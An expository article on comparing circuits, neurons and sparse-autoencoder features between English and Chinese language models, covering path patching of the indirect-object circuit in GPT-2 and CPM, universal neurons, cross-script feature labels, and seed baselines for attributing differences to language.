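English BERT and Chinese BERT each have a head that links objects to their verbs, but attention scores alone don't show whether either model uses that link to predict a word. Circuit studies test this by changing what a component does and measuring how the prediction changes. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct such comparison between an English and a Chinese model, using two decoders instead of BERT.

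### Path patching on one sentence pair

Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", a competent model predicts "Mary". To find out which heads are responsible, a researcher needs a second, "corrupted" sentence that changes the answer but little else. One option is "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "Susan". The researcher then measures how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "Susan". Path patching proceeds as follows:

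1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the first sentence again, but give one head the output it had on the corrupted sentence. Keep all the other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can't reach the prediction through them.
3. Record how much the lead of "Mary" over "Susan" changes.
4. After doing this for all heads, take the ones with the largest effect and work backwards. Change an earlier head, let the change reach only one of these important heads, and measure the lead again.

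Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 points before the replacement and by 1 point after it. Changing the head's output removed three quarters of the lead, so that output matters a great deal. The fourth step finds the heads that supply this head with information, and repeating that step gives a circuit.

The method finds only components that behave differently on the two sentences. A head that detects that a person's name should come next would have the same output on both, so replacing it would change nothing, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the circuit depends heavily on how researchers construct the pairs. They therefore also use information flow routes, which estimates each head's contribution from a single sentence but tends to find larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

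### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and CPM

Kevin Wang and other researchers traced the circuit for sentences like these in GPT-2 small, an English decoder, in a study published in 2023. By their account, the model notices that one name occurs twice, stops attending to it and copies the other. Several kinds of head divide the work:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Susan" to the first and so register the repetition.
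- Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. They rely on previous-token heads, which record what came before each token, and give the model a second way to detect the repetition.
- S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject, use this information at the end of the sentence to steer later heads away from "Susan".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.
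- Negative name movers lower the score of the names they attend to.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese decoder that has the same architecture and number of parameters, a distilled version of CPM-Generate. They had ChatGPT translate 15 sentence templates and the names into Chinese, and asked native speakers to check the result. The published Chinese example uses the bǎ construction, which puts the snack before the verb "gave", but the names appear in the same order as in English.

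They found these heads, numbering layers and heads from zero:

| Role | GPT-2 small | CPM |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | present, numbers unclear | 7.0 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none found |
| Copy suppression | none listed | 11.2 |

(The published diagram repeats the four induction heads of GPT-2 as its S-inhibition heads, which is probably a slip.)

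The sequence of roles and the rough depth of each are largely the same in GPT-2 and CPM. The head numbers mostly differ, as one would expect. Head 5.5 is an induction head in both models, but three of GPT-2's 12 heads in that layer are induction heads, so any head CPM used there would have had a one in four chance of matching.

For some of the Chinese heads, the evidence includes more than attention patterns. When the researchers switched off head 7.0, the name movers began to promote both names instead of only the correct one, as expected if head 7.0 keeps them from attending to the repeated name.

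The circuits differ in their last step. GPT-2's negative name movers use information from the S-inhibition heads, while CPM's copy-suppression head takes it directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name. This difference may have little to do with Chinese. Callum McDougall and others first described copy suppression in detail in 2023, in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, an English model. That head is one of the two negative name movers in the table, so the two models may differ more in which name they suppress than in how they suppress it.

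The models also differ in how well they do the task:

| Model | Right name scores above the other name | Right name is the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| CPM | 84.5% | 57.5% |

In 27% of the sentences, CPM prefers the right name to the wrong one but ranks some other token above both. The circuit therefore explains why CPM prefers one name to the other, but often doesn't explain what CPM predicts. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of either model's performance the circuit would preserve on its own. They judge the two circuits to be "nearly the same" by matching roles, without measuring how much the circuits overlap.

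### Shared heads inside multilingual models

Zhang and colleagues measured overlap in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They ran 50 English and 50 Chinese sentences through it and counted how often each head contributed substantially. The correlation between the English and Chinese counts was 0.72. As a control, they compared the English name task with an unrelated English task about past tenses and found a correlation of 0.48.

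Neither number measures agreement between GPT-2 and CPM. In BLOOM, each head has the same index and weights whichever language it reads, so the researchers can compare the counts head by head. In separately trained models, they would first have to decide which heads correspond, and choosing the most similar ones would raise the correlation. The control value is also fairly high, probably because some heads are useful for almost any text.

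The past-tense task tests how one model handles a grammatical difference between languages. In English, the model has to change the verb to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked", while in Chinese the verb stays the same. BLOOM did badly on the Chinese version, so the researchers switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, another multilingual model, and used 62 verbs.

In both languages, the model relies on a few heads in layer 21 that copy the verb. Removing them lowered the correct verb's rank among the predictions by about 142 places in English and about 202 in Chinese. For English, the model also uses the feed-forward networks in the last four layers and two heads in layer 19 that suppress the present tense. Without those networks, the model preferred the past form to the present form for 47% of English verbs instead of 97%. In Chinese, removing the networks hardly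 changed the share of verbs that the model ranked first, which went from about 25% to 24%.

That change is about one verb out of 62. But the model originally ranked only about 16 Chinese verbs first, so the test had little chance of detecting damage. The two tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with the completion particle -le, so they may help with other kinds of Chinese sentence. Because Qwen2 learned both languages, the result doesn't show what a purely Chinese model would do. Such a model would probably lack specialised heads for English verb endings, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

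Even a shared head can respond to different information in each language. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examine why a head attends where it does. If $x_d$ is the activation of the token a head attends from and $x_s$ that of the token it attends to, the attention score before normalisation is

$$x_d^T\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^T u_k)(v_k^T x_s),$$

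where $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $u_k$, $v_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from its singular value decomposition. Each activation is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. The score therefore splits into many small contributions, each from one component along one direction. Franco and colleagues remove the most important contributions until the head stops attending to the token, and call the removed ones "signals".

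Applying the method to the name task in four languages showed that the languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to a language. Related languages had more similar circuits. Finding the same roles in GPT-2 and CPM therefore doesn't establish that their heads recognise a repeated name in the same way.

The method also finds several circuits for the task within a single English model. In GPT-2, the circuit depends strongly on the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M it is more sensitive to small changes in wording. Comparing a single English circuit with a single Chinese one averages over this variation, and translation may change which variants are included.

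### Five ways for two circuits to match

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for a match between components of two models. He lists four other similarities, each of which would make a match more convincing: the components might emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to the same region of weight or activation space.

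GPT-2 and CPM match mainly in what their components do and how they interact. Trott cites this match as an example of similar circuit structure across languages. Their depths are also similar. Testing whether the heads emerge at the same time would require copies of both models saved during training.

Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine separate training runs per size. In each run, Trott calculated every head's average attention to the previous token at 16 points in training and recorded the highest value. Strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. Larger models developed it slightly earlier, faster and more strongly. The layer where these heads appeared varied more between runs, though later layers generally attended less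 to the previous token.

The curves from two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those from runs of different sizes 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the narrow range of starting points is better evidence of similarity. But all the runs used the same English training data, so they don't show whether a Chinese model would develop these heads at the same time.

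Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe what circuits in different models have in common, even if software could soon trace the circuits of every new model from scratch. Such software would have a more immediate benefit for the English and Chinese comparison, because it could search for circuits without starting from the one known in GPT-2.

### The risk of finding a known circuit

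Zhang and colleagues followed the steps of the original GPT-2 study, used its tests for each kind of head, and gave the heads in the Chinese model the same names. Among 144 heads, some will always score highest on a test for copying names or attending to repeated tokens. The task also limits the possible solutions, since any model that solves it has to detect the repeated name and produce the other one. Calling whichever heads do this "duplicate-token heads" and "name movers" may make the two circuits look more alike than they are.

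Induction heads are weak evidence for a shared circuit. They occur in transformers of many sizes and help predict almost any text, so CPM would probably have them even if it solved the name task differently.

There are also good reasons to take the match seriously. Path patching selected the heads by their effect on the prediction before the researchers assigned roles to them. Removing head 7.0 had the expected effect on the name movers, when it could have had none. Zhang and colleagues also reported a copy-suppression head where the GPT-2 circuit has negative name movers, so they didn't force every head in the Chinese circuit into an existing category. The shared task didn't guarantee a match either. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that research on toy models has found different algorithms for the same task.

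The objection is strongest against the claim that the two circuits are nearly the same, and much weaker against the claim that both models detect the repeated name and copy the other name. In a fairer test, researchers who don't know the GPT-2 circuit would describe the Chinese one. They could also run the same role tests on a model that can't do the task. If that model also appeared to have name movers and S-inhibition heads, those labels would be poor evidence of a circuit.

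### Neurons shared between training runs

This problem affects neuron studies less because researchers can compare every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other without first deciding what any of them does.

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELMo, which differ in architecture, training task or both, by running English text through them. For each neuron in a layer, the paper identified the most strongly correlated neuron in a layer of another model, then averaged these correlations. The models had little in common by this measure, although their representations as a whole were fairly similar when measured with CKA. Similarity was highest when each neuron was predicted from all the neurons in a layer of the other model together, because the information was often present in both models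 but spread over different neurons.

In that study, a "neuron" is one of the coordinates of a token's activation. Since these don't correspond between separately trained models, the hidden units inside the feed-forward network are better candidates for a match. Each layer computes

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}},$$

and the function $\sigma$ acts on every hidden unit separately. One can renumber these units without changing the output, but generally can't mix them with a rotation. Two models could therefore learn the same units in a different order.

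Gurnee and colleagues looked for such units in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the best match in each of the others and subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Bigr).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. For $\bar\rho$, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer of model $m$ with random mixtures of those neurons. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.55. They call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold.

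In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test. The proportion was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Since the models compared share their architecture and training data, the proportion would probably not be much higher for models trained on different languages.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, applying a similar test over 5 million tokens. The proportion of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. The final figure was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage the researchers checked.

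Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while switching off all the other neurons had minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. The result is surprising enough to need replication before anyone relies on it.

Many universal neurons would have no exact counterpart in a Chinese model. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to tokens that begin with a particular letter, and Gurnee and colleagues found these for 18 of the 26 English letters. Neurons that track a token's position, or a topic such as medicine, are more likely to carry over. Testing them would require matching words across translations, because the correlations compare activations on identical tokens.

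A finding about what kinds of neuron a layer contains can carry over to other models even when most individual neurons have no match. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related words become more common after the middle layers. Close to the output, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. The same pattern appears in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

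### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which may be one reason for the low percentages. Researchers therefore try to split activations into simpler parts, called features, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. In one common version, the reconstruction of an activation $x$ is

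$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{lat}})\bigr)+b,$$

where TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in another. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the features' directions, rather than to sentences, to test whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two dictionaries. In the middle layers of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models, the paired features were arranged much more similarly than randomly paired ones.

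The result applies only to a selected set of features. Lan and colleagues discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared at least one word among their top five tokens. This filtering is a reasonable way to remove bad matches, but it raised the scores considerably, and they now describe the features that match well rather than the whole dictionary. The method also requires both models to use the same tokeniser, so it cannot compare English BERT with Chinese BERT.

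A more basic difficulty is that the dictionary depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features even when only the random seed differs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Before concluding that a Chinese model lacks a feature found in an English model, researchers would need to know how often that feature is missing from other dictionaries for the English model.

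Ognev and colleagues avoid this problem by training one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features. In about half of the training steps, the active features depend on all four models jointly. In the rest, they depend on a single model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. Training also requires each model's features to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

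Used this way, the shared dictionary explains an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Its features also correlate 1.8 times as strongly between models as features matched after separate training. Researchers can apply the existing dictionary and its descriptions to a new model by adding only a new encoder and decoder.

This is good evidence that one set of features can be used for several models, but weaker evidence that the models already had the same features, because the training rewards agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

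*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports partial agreement between models on individual features. It connects several models to a common space, trains one autoencoder there, and compares which inputs activate each feature most strongly in different models. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap is 0.57, meaning that 57% of the inputs on either model's list are on both lists. The same feature can therefore respond most strongly to somewhat different inputs in each model, even though the models share an autoencoder.

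Neither shared dictionary has been tested on separately trained English and Chinese models. SharedSAE handles different tokenisers by cutting each text into pieces that are identical in every model, which is impossible for a sentence and its translation. Matching words across the two languages might work instead, but matching errors would lower the apparent agreement between the features.

### Feature labels in another language or script

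Most users of these dictionaries rely on short labels for the features, such as "political leaders". A language model writes each label after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether the labels also hold in other languages and scripts, mainly in the multilingual model Gemma-3-27B.

Serbian makes a useful test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing the words. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which features were active at the last token. Overlap is the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for either:

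| What changes between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language, same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Language, script and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

Many features thus respond to meaning across languages. Karne then selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than grammar or script. If a label is accurate, its feature should also be active for other versions of the same sentence. The table shows how often it was not:

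| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to respond to the content about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. For example, one feature labelled "political leaders" responded to a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

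Part of the gap between languages arises because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. This can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, because Karne used neither to choose the features. Karne suggests that features respond less reliably to forms that were rare in training, and Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four. But when a feature fails to respond, the model hasn't necessarily lost the content, because a related feature may have responded instead.

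All these comparisons are within one model, where feature 3041 is the same direction whatever the language. In a separately trained Chinese model, researchers would have to look for a counterpart. Karne's results suggest that an English label would be an unreliable guide to what that counterpart responds to, so researchers would need to check the label on Chinese text, in both simplified and traditional characters, before relying on it.

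## Separating the effect of language from seed, data and training length

Serbian has two alphabets, so Karne could change only the script of a sentence. Comparing English and Chinese BERT doesn't isolate language in the same way, because the two models also differ in many other ways. Language is therefore only one of several possible reasons why the best head for objects scores 12 points lower in Chinese BERT than in English BERT.

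| What differs besides language | How it could pass for an effect of language | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Two English models also differ from each other | Train several models per language |
| Subject matter and genre | English BERT learned from books as well as Wikipedia | Train both models on translations of the same documents |
| Amount of text | A model with less text learns rare words badly | Cut the larger corpus down |
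| Vocabulary and unit of text | Chinese BERT has to assemble words from characters | Give the Chinese model whole words, or the English one single letters |
| Training length | Activations keep changing as training continues | Match the number of training steps |
| Test sentences | Treebanks differ in content and annotation | Use parallel sentences with one annotation scheme |

Some differences between models trained on different languages are hard to separate from language even in principle. Writing without spaces is part of written Chinese, and the topics in Chinese Wikipedia depend on who reads and writes Chinese. Someone who only wants to know if a finding holds for the released Chinese model doesn't have to hold any of these differences fixed, but someone who wants to attribute a result to the language needs to hold at least some of them fixed.

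### Subtracting the seed baseline

Suppose a researcher trains several English models $E_1, E_2, \dots$ and several Chinese models $C_1, C_2, \dots$, keeping as much else as possible the same. Let $D(A,B)$ be any measure of how much two models differ. The part that the seed can't explain is

$$\text{excess}=\overline{D(E_i,C_j)}-\tfrac12\Bigl(\overline{D(E_i,E_k)}+\overline{D(C_j,C_l)}\Bigr),$$

where each bar means the average over all pairs of different models. If the language makes no difference, the excess should be close to zero.

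For example, suppose the object heads of three English models are in layers 6, 8 and 8, and those of three Chinese models are in layers 7, 7 and 9. A researcher with only one model per language might find a gap of three layers and conclude that Chinese models process syntax later. But the average gap is 1.2 layers between an English model and a Chinese one, and 1.3 layers between two models of the same language, so these six models show no sign of a language effect.

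Few models allow this comparison. Trott notes that most developers release neither several seeds nor checkpoints from during training, and names the Pythia suite and OLMo 2 as exceptions. For English BERT, the 25 MultiBERTs give 300 pairs of models trained with different seeds, although pairs that share a model are not independent. Google's Chinese BERT is a single training run, so it can't show how much results vary between seeds.

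### How much BERT varies with the seed

Even fine-tuning the same model repeatedly can give quite different results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the released English BERT on MNLI, a large English dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

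On new MNLI examples, the 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set in which simple shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, often give the wrong answer. One type of example asks whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these examples ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a similar test with passive sentences, no copy scored above 4%. BERT's failure on these passives therefore holds for every copy, but whether it ignores who did what to whom depends on which copy a researcher examines.

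McCoy and colleagues suspected that the variation would be larger still if someone also repeated the pretraining. Sellam and colleagues could test this with the MultiBERTs. They fine-tuned each model five times per task and calculated how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer:

| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 95.0% | 94.1% |
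| Inference (MNLI) | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, examples where the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The pretraining seed makes little difference on ordinary examples, but on difficult ones accuracy varied by nearly 20 points between seeds.

Their other experiment is closer to a study of the model's internals. They trained a small network, much like a probe, on the frozen activations of each MultiBERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then measured how strongly its choices for 60 occupations followed the share of women in each occupation. Accuracy was about 63% for all seeds, but the correlation with the occupational statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Because training the small network adds some noise, they also trained 25 of these networks on each of five MultiBERTs. One model had an average correlation of 0.37 and another 0.57, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009).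 A probe for a social association could therefore give quite different answers for Chinese BERT and English BERT even if the language made no difference.

The released English BERT also isn't typical of the 25 MultiBERTs. It did better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions, but they scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test. The seed may not be the only cause, because Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs for two million steps instead of one million, on a newer copy of the data. For five seeds, they also compared the model at one million steps with the same model at two million. The extra training raised MNLI accuracy from 83.7% to 84.4%, a small gain that was clear because each comparison held the seed fixed. Two smaller tasks showed no reliable change.

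### Many sentences, one model

The head studies of English and Chinese BERT used thousands of sentences, but only one model each. Sellam and colleagues propose a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that takes both kinds of uncertainty into account:

1. Draw as many models as there are seeds, at random and with repeats.
2. Draw as many test examples as there are in the test set, in the same way.
3. Recompute the score on the drawn models and examples.
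4. Repeat this many times and look at the spread.

Two ways of reducing the gender correlation scored 0.256 and 0.192. Resampling both models and examples gave p = 0.13, so the difference could easily be chance. Resampling only the examples gave p = 0.05, and resampling only the models gave p = 0.005. Ignoring either source of variation makes a result look more certain than it is, and a study with a single model has to ignore the variation between models.

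Even with only one Chinese BERT, researchers can run the same analysis on all 25 MultiBERTs and check whether the Chinese result falls within the range of the English results. If it does, the seed alone could explain the difference. If it falls far outside, something else probably contributes, though not necessarily the language. Analyzing attention heads suits this check because it requires no training.

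### Newer seed studies

How much results vary between seeds depends on what is measured. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from first training on artificial bracket sequences. Over three seeds, the extra training raised the average score on ordinary tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which supports a firm conclusion that it helps on those tasks. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while scores varied by 1.6 points among the models without the extra training, so these runs don't support a conclusion about grammar.

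How much models differ between seeds also depends on training length, model size and the kind of word. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The models differ little at first, then quickly become more alike, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smallest never do. The models also agree more on frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. A seed baseline measured at another stage of training, or on other words, could therefore be too high or too low.

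Large-scale patterns inside a model seem fairly stable across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses CKA to measure the similarity between all pairs of layers within a model, and finds very similar patterns in three runs with different seeds. However, two models can have the same pattern of similarity among their own layers and still arrange their representations of sentences differently. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how sensitive a small model's attention heads are to different kinds of token, and repeats the analysis for four seeds. The overall shape of the map recurs, including a separate region for spacing tokens, but some differences remain unexplained, and the paper examines only the first seed closely.

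Individual training runs may also be outliers. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), earlier work on repeated Pythia training found that development was broadly stable, with a few clear outliers. If a study has only one model per language, an outlier would look like a difference between languages. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) guards against outliers by repeating its search for heads that help with ambiguous words in all nine released runs of Pythia-14M.

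### Forty matched models

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) made the most careful attempt so far to separate language from these other factors. They asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 decoders with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, as in BERT-base. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

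All the models have about 310 million parameters and use the same tokeniser and training recipe. The text comes from BabyBabelLM, a collection of material suitable for children, such as transcribed conversations, children's books and subtitles. The mixture of genres varies somewhat between languages. Each training step processes 32,768 tokens, so 1,500 steps cover about 49 million tokens and 3,000 steps cover about 98 million. Every bilingual model trains for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on the other language, in alternating blocks.

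Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Procrustes rotation between each pair of models, using 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English terms, from areas such as food, family and law, on 50 contrasts that they had fixed in advance, such as individualism and collectivism, rice and bread, or white and red. For contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$D_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{w\in\mathcal C}\bigl|\langle x^a_w,\hat u^a_i\rangle-\langle x^b_w,\hat u^b_i\rangle\bigr| .$$

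Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of 1,000 terms, $x_w$ is the activation for term $w$, and $\hat u_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from one end of the contrast to the other.

Their example is "wedding dress", which a model that has also learned another language might place differently between white and red. Here is how the calculation works with invented numbers. Say that both models put "white" at $(1,0)$ and "red" at $(4,4)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat u=(0.6,0.8)$. The English-only model puts "wedding dress" at $(2,1)$, and the bilingual model puts it at $(3,2)$. The projections are

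$$0.6\cdot 2+0.8\cdot 1=2.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\cdot 3+0.8\cdot 2=3.4 ,$$

so the term has moved 1.4 towards red. On the same scale, "white" is at 0.6 and "red" at 5.6, which means that "wedding dress" has gone from 28% of the way to 56%. If two English-only models with different seeds typically disagree by 1.2, only the remaining 0.2 calls for another explanation.

Mukherjee and colleagues average the disagreement over terms and contrasts, then subtract the same average for English-only models with different seeds. The table gives the median of this excess across the eight languages.

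| English steps (English-only / bilingual) | Total steps (English-only / bilingual) | English documents | Seed baseline | Median excess | Excess relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Same | 2.258 | 0.16 | 7% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Different | 2.258 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Same | 3.204 | 0.53 | 17% |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Different | 3.204 | 0.32 | 10% |

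The reported excess is positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four conditions). It appears by the first saved checkpoint, after 500 steps, and is largest on average in the middle layers. The same term can move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. The effect isn't specifically cultural, since 100 common physical words, such as words for body parts, had an average excess of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main terms.

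### How far the result depends on the alignment

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the disagreement remains after alignment. But the rotation can't affect this measure. If $W$ rotates all of model $a$'s vectors, it rotates the term and the contrast together, and

$$\langle x^aW,\hat u^aW\rangle=\langle x^a,\hat u^a\rangle .$$

A rotation fitted on token embeddings gives exactly the same average excess, 0.386, as one fitted on later activations, and the number of alignment words makes no difference. Neither check could have failed, because every projection stays the same whichever rotation is used. An affine map can change the projections, and the excess was larger with an affine map, at 0.580.

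This doesn't undermine the measured disagreement, because the projections compare where a term lies within each model, which doesn't require alignment. But it weakens the claim that models agree on familiar words and disagree on new ones. Supporting that claim would require computing the same projections for the 3,000 alignment words and finding less disagreement there.

The contrast between inputs and later layers is also much smaller relative to the seed baselines. The average excess is 0.014 for token embeddings and 0.386 for contextual activations, but two English-only models also differ far more in their contextual activations. As a share of the seed baseline, the excess is about 11% for embeddings and 14% for contextual activations. The peak in the middle layers is more robust, because it persists when all vectors have the same length.

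### Whether the second language causes the difference

The seed baseline is the weakest part of the design. At each training length it uses only three pairs of English-only models, and their disagreements have a standard deviation of 0.18 at 1,500 steps and 0.30 at 3,000. The excess is therefore about one standard deviation in three of the four conditions and just under two in the other. Each bilingual condition has only one seed. The 32 comparisons aren't independent, because the languages share the same few English-only reference models. If one of those models were unusual, the excess would rise for all eight languages together.

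The noise may be large. With equal total training, using different English documents lowers the excess from 0.53 to 0.32, even though different documents should, if anything, make the models less alike. This drop of 0.21 is also larger than the entire excess with equal English.

The two training comparisons also do not establish that the other language contributes to the excess. The first matches the models on the amount of English, so the bilingual model has trained for twice as many steps. The second matches them on total training, so the English-only model has seen twice as much English. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the first comparison rules out a shortage of English as the only explanation, and the second rules out extra training. Both statements are true, but extra training could produce the excess in the first comparison and a shortage of English could produce it in the second,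 with no contribution from the other language.

The baselines show that this is a real possibility. Disagreement between English-only models rises from 2.26 at 1,500 steps to 3.20 at 3,000 steps. If an English-only model at 1,500 steps and another at 3,000 disagreed by the midpoint, 2.73, that would exceed the 1,500-step baseline by 0.47. This is more than twice the excess that Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to language when English exposure is equal. They don't report comparing English-only models with different training lengths, although doing so would need no new kind of model.

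Comparing bilingual models with each other would be better still. An English–Chinese model and an English–French model are trained on the same amount of English and for the same total length. If they differ more on English terms than two English–Chinese models with different seeds do, neither a shortage of English nor extra training can be the cause. This comparison needs several seeds for each language pair, which Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend for future work.

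### Languages that differ only in their tokens

Another possible control is a second language with the same grammar and meanings as the first. K, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made one by adding a large constant to the code number of every character in English Wikipedia. The resulting Fake-English has the same sentences as the original but shares no characters with it.

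They pretrained bilingual BERT models on a first language, either English or Fake-English, and a second language. They then fine-tuned the models on the inference task in the first language and tested them in the second. Guessing on this task would be right 33% of the time. In two further versions, they destroyed parts of the languages' structure. In one, they shuffled the words of each sentence in both languages during pretraining. In the other, they replaced the second language's text with random words drawn at their usual frequencies.

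| Second language | With English | With Fake-English | Fake-English, words shuffled | Fake-English, word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% | 34.4% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% | 36.3% |

Changing every token in English lowers the score by at most 1.4 points, consistent with the small loss Wu and colleagues found without shared vocabulary. K and colleagues conclude that similar structure matters much more than shared words. However, shuffling may exaggerate the importance of word order, because the models learned from scrambled sentences and then had to do the task on normal ones.

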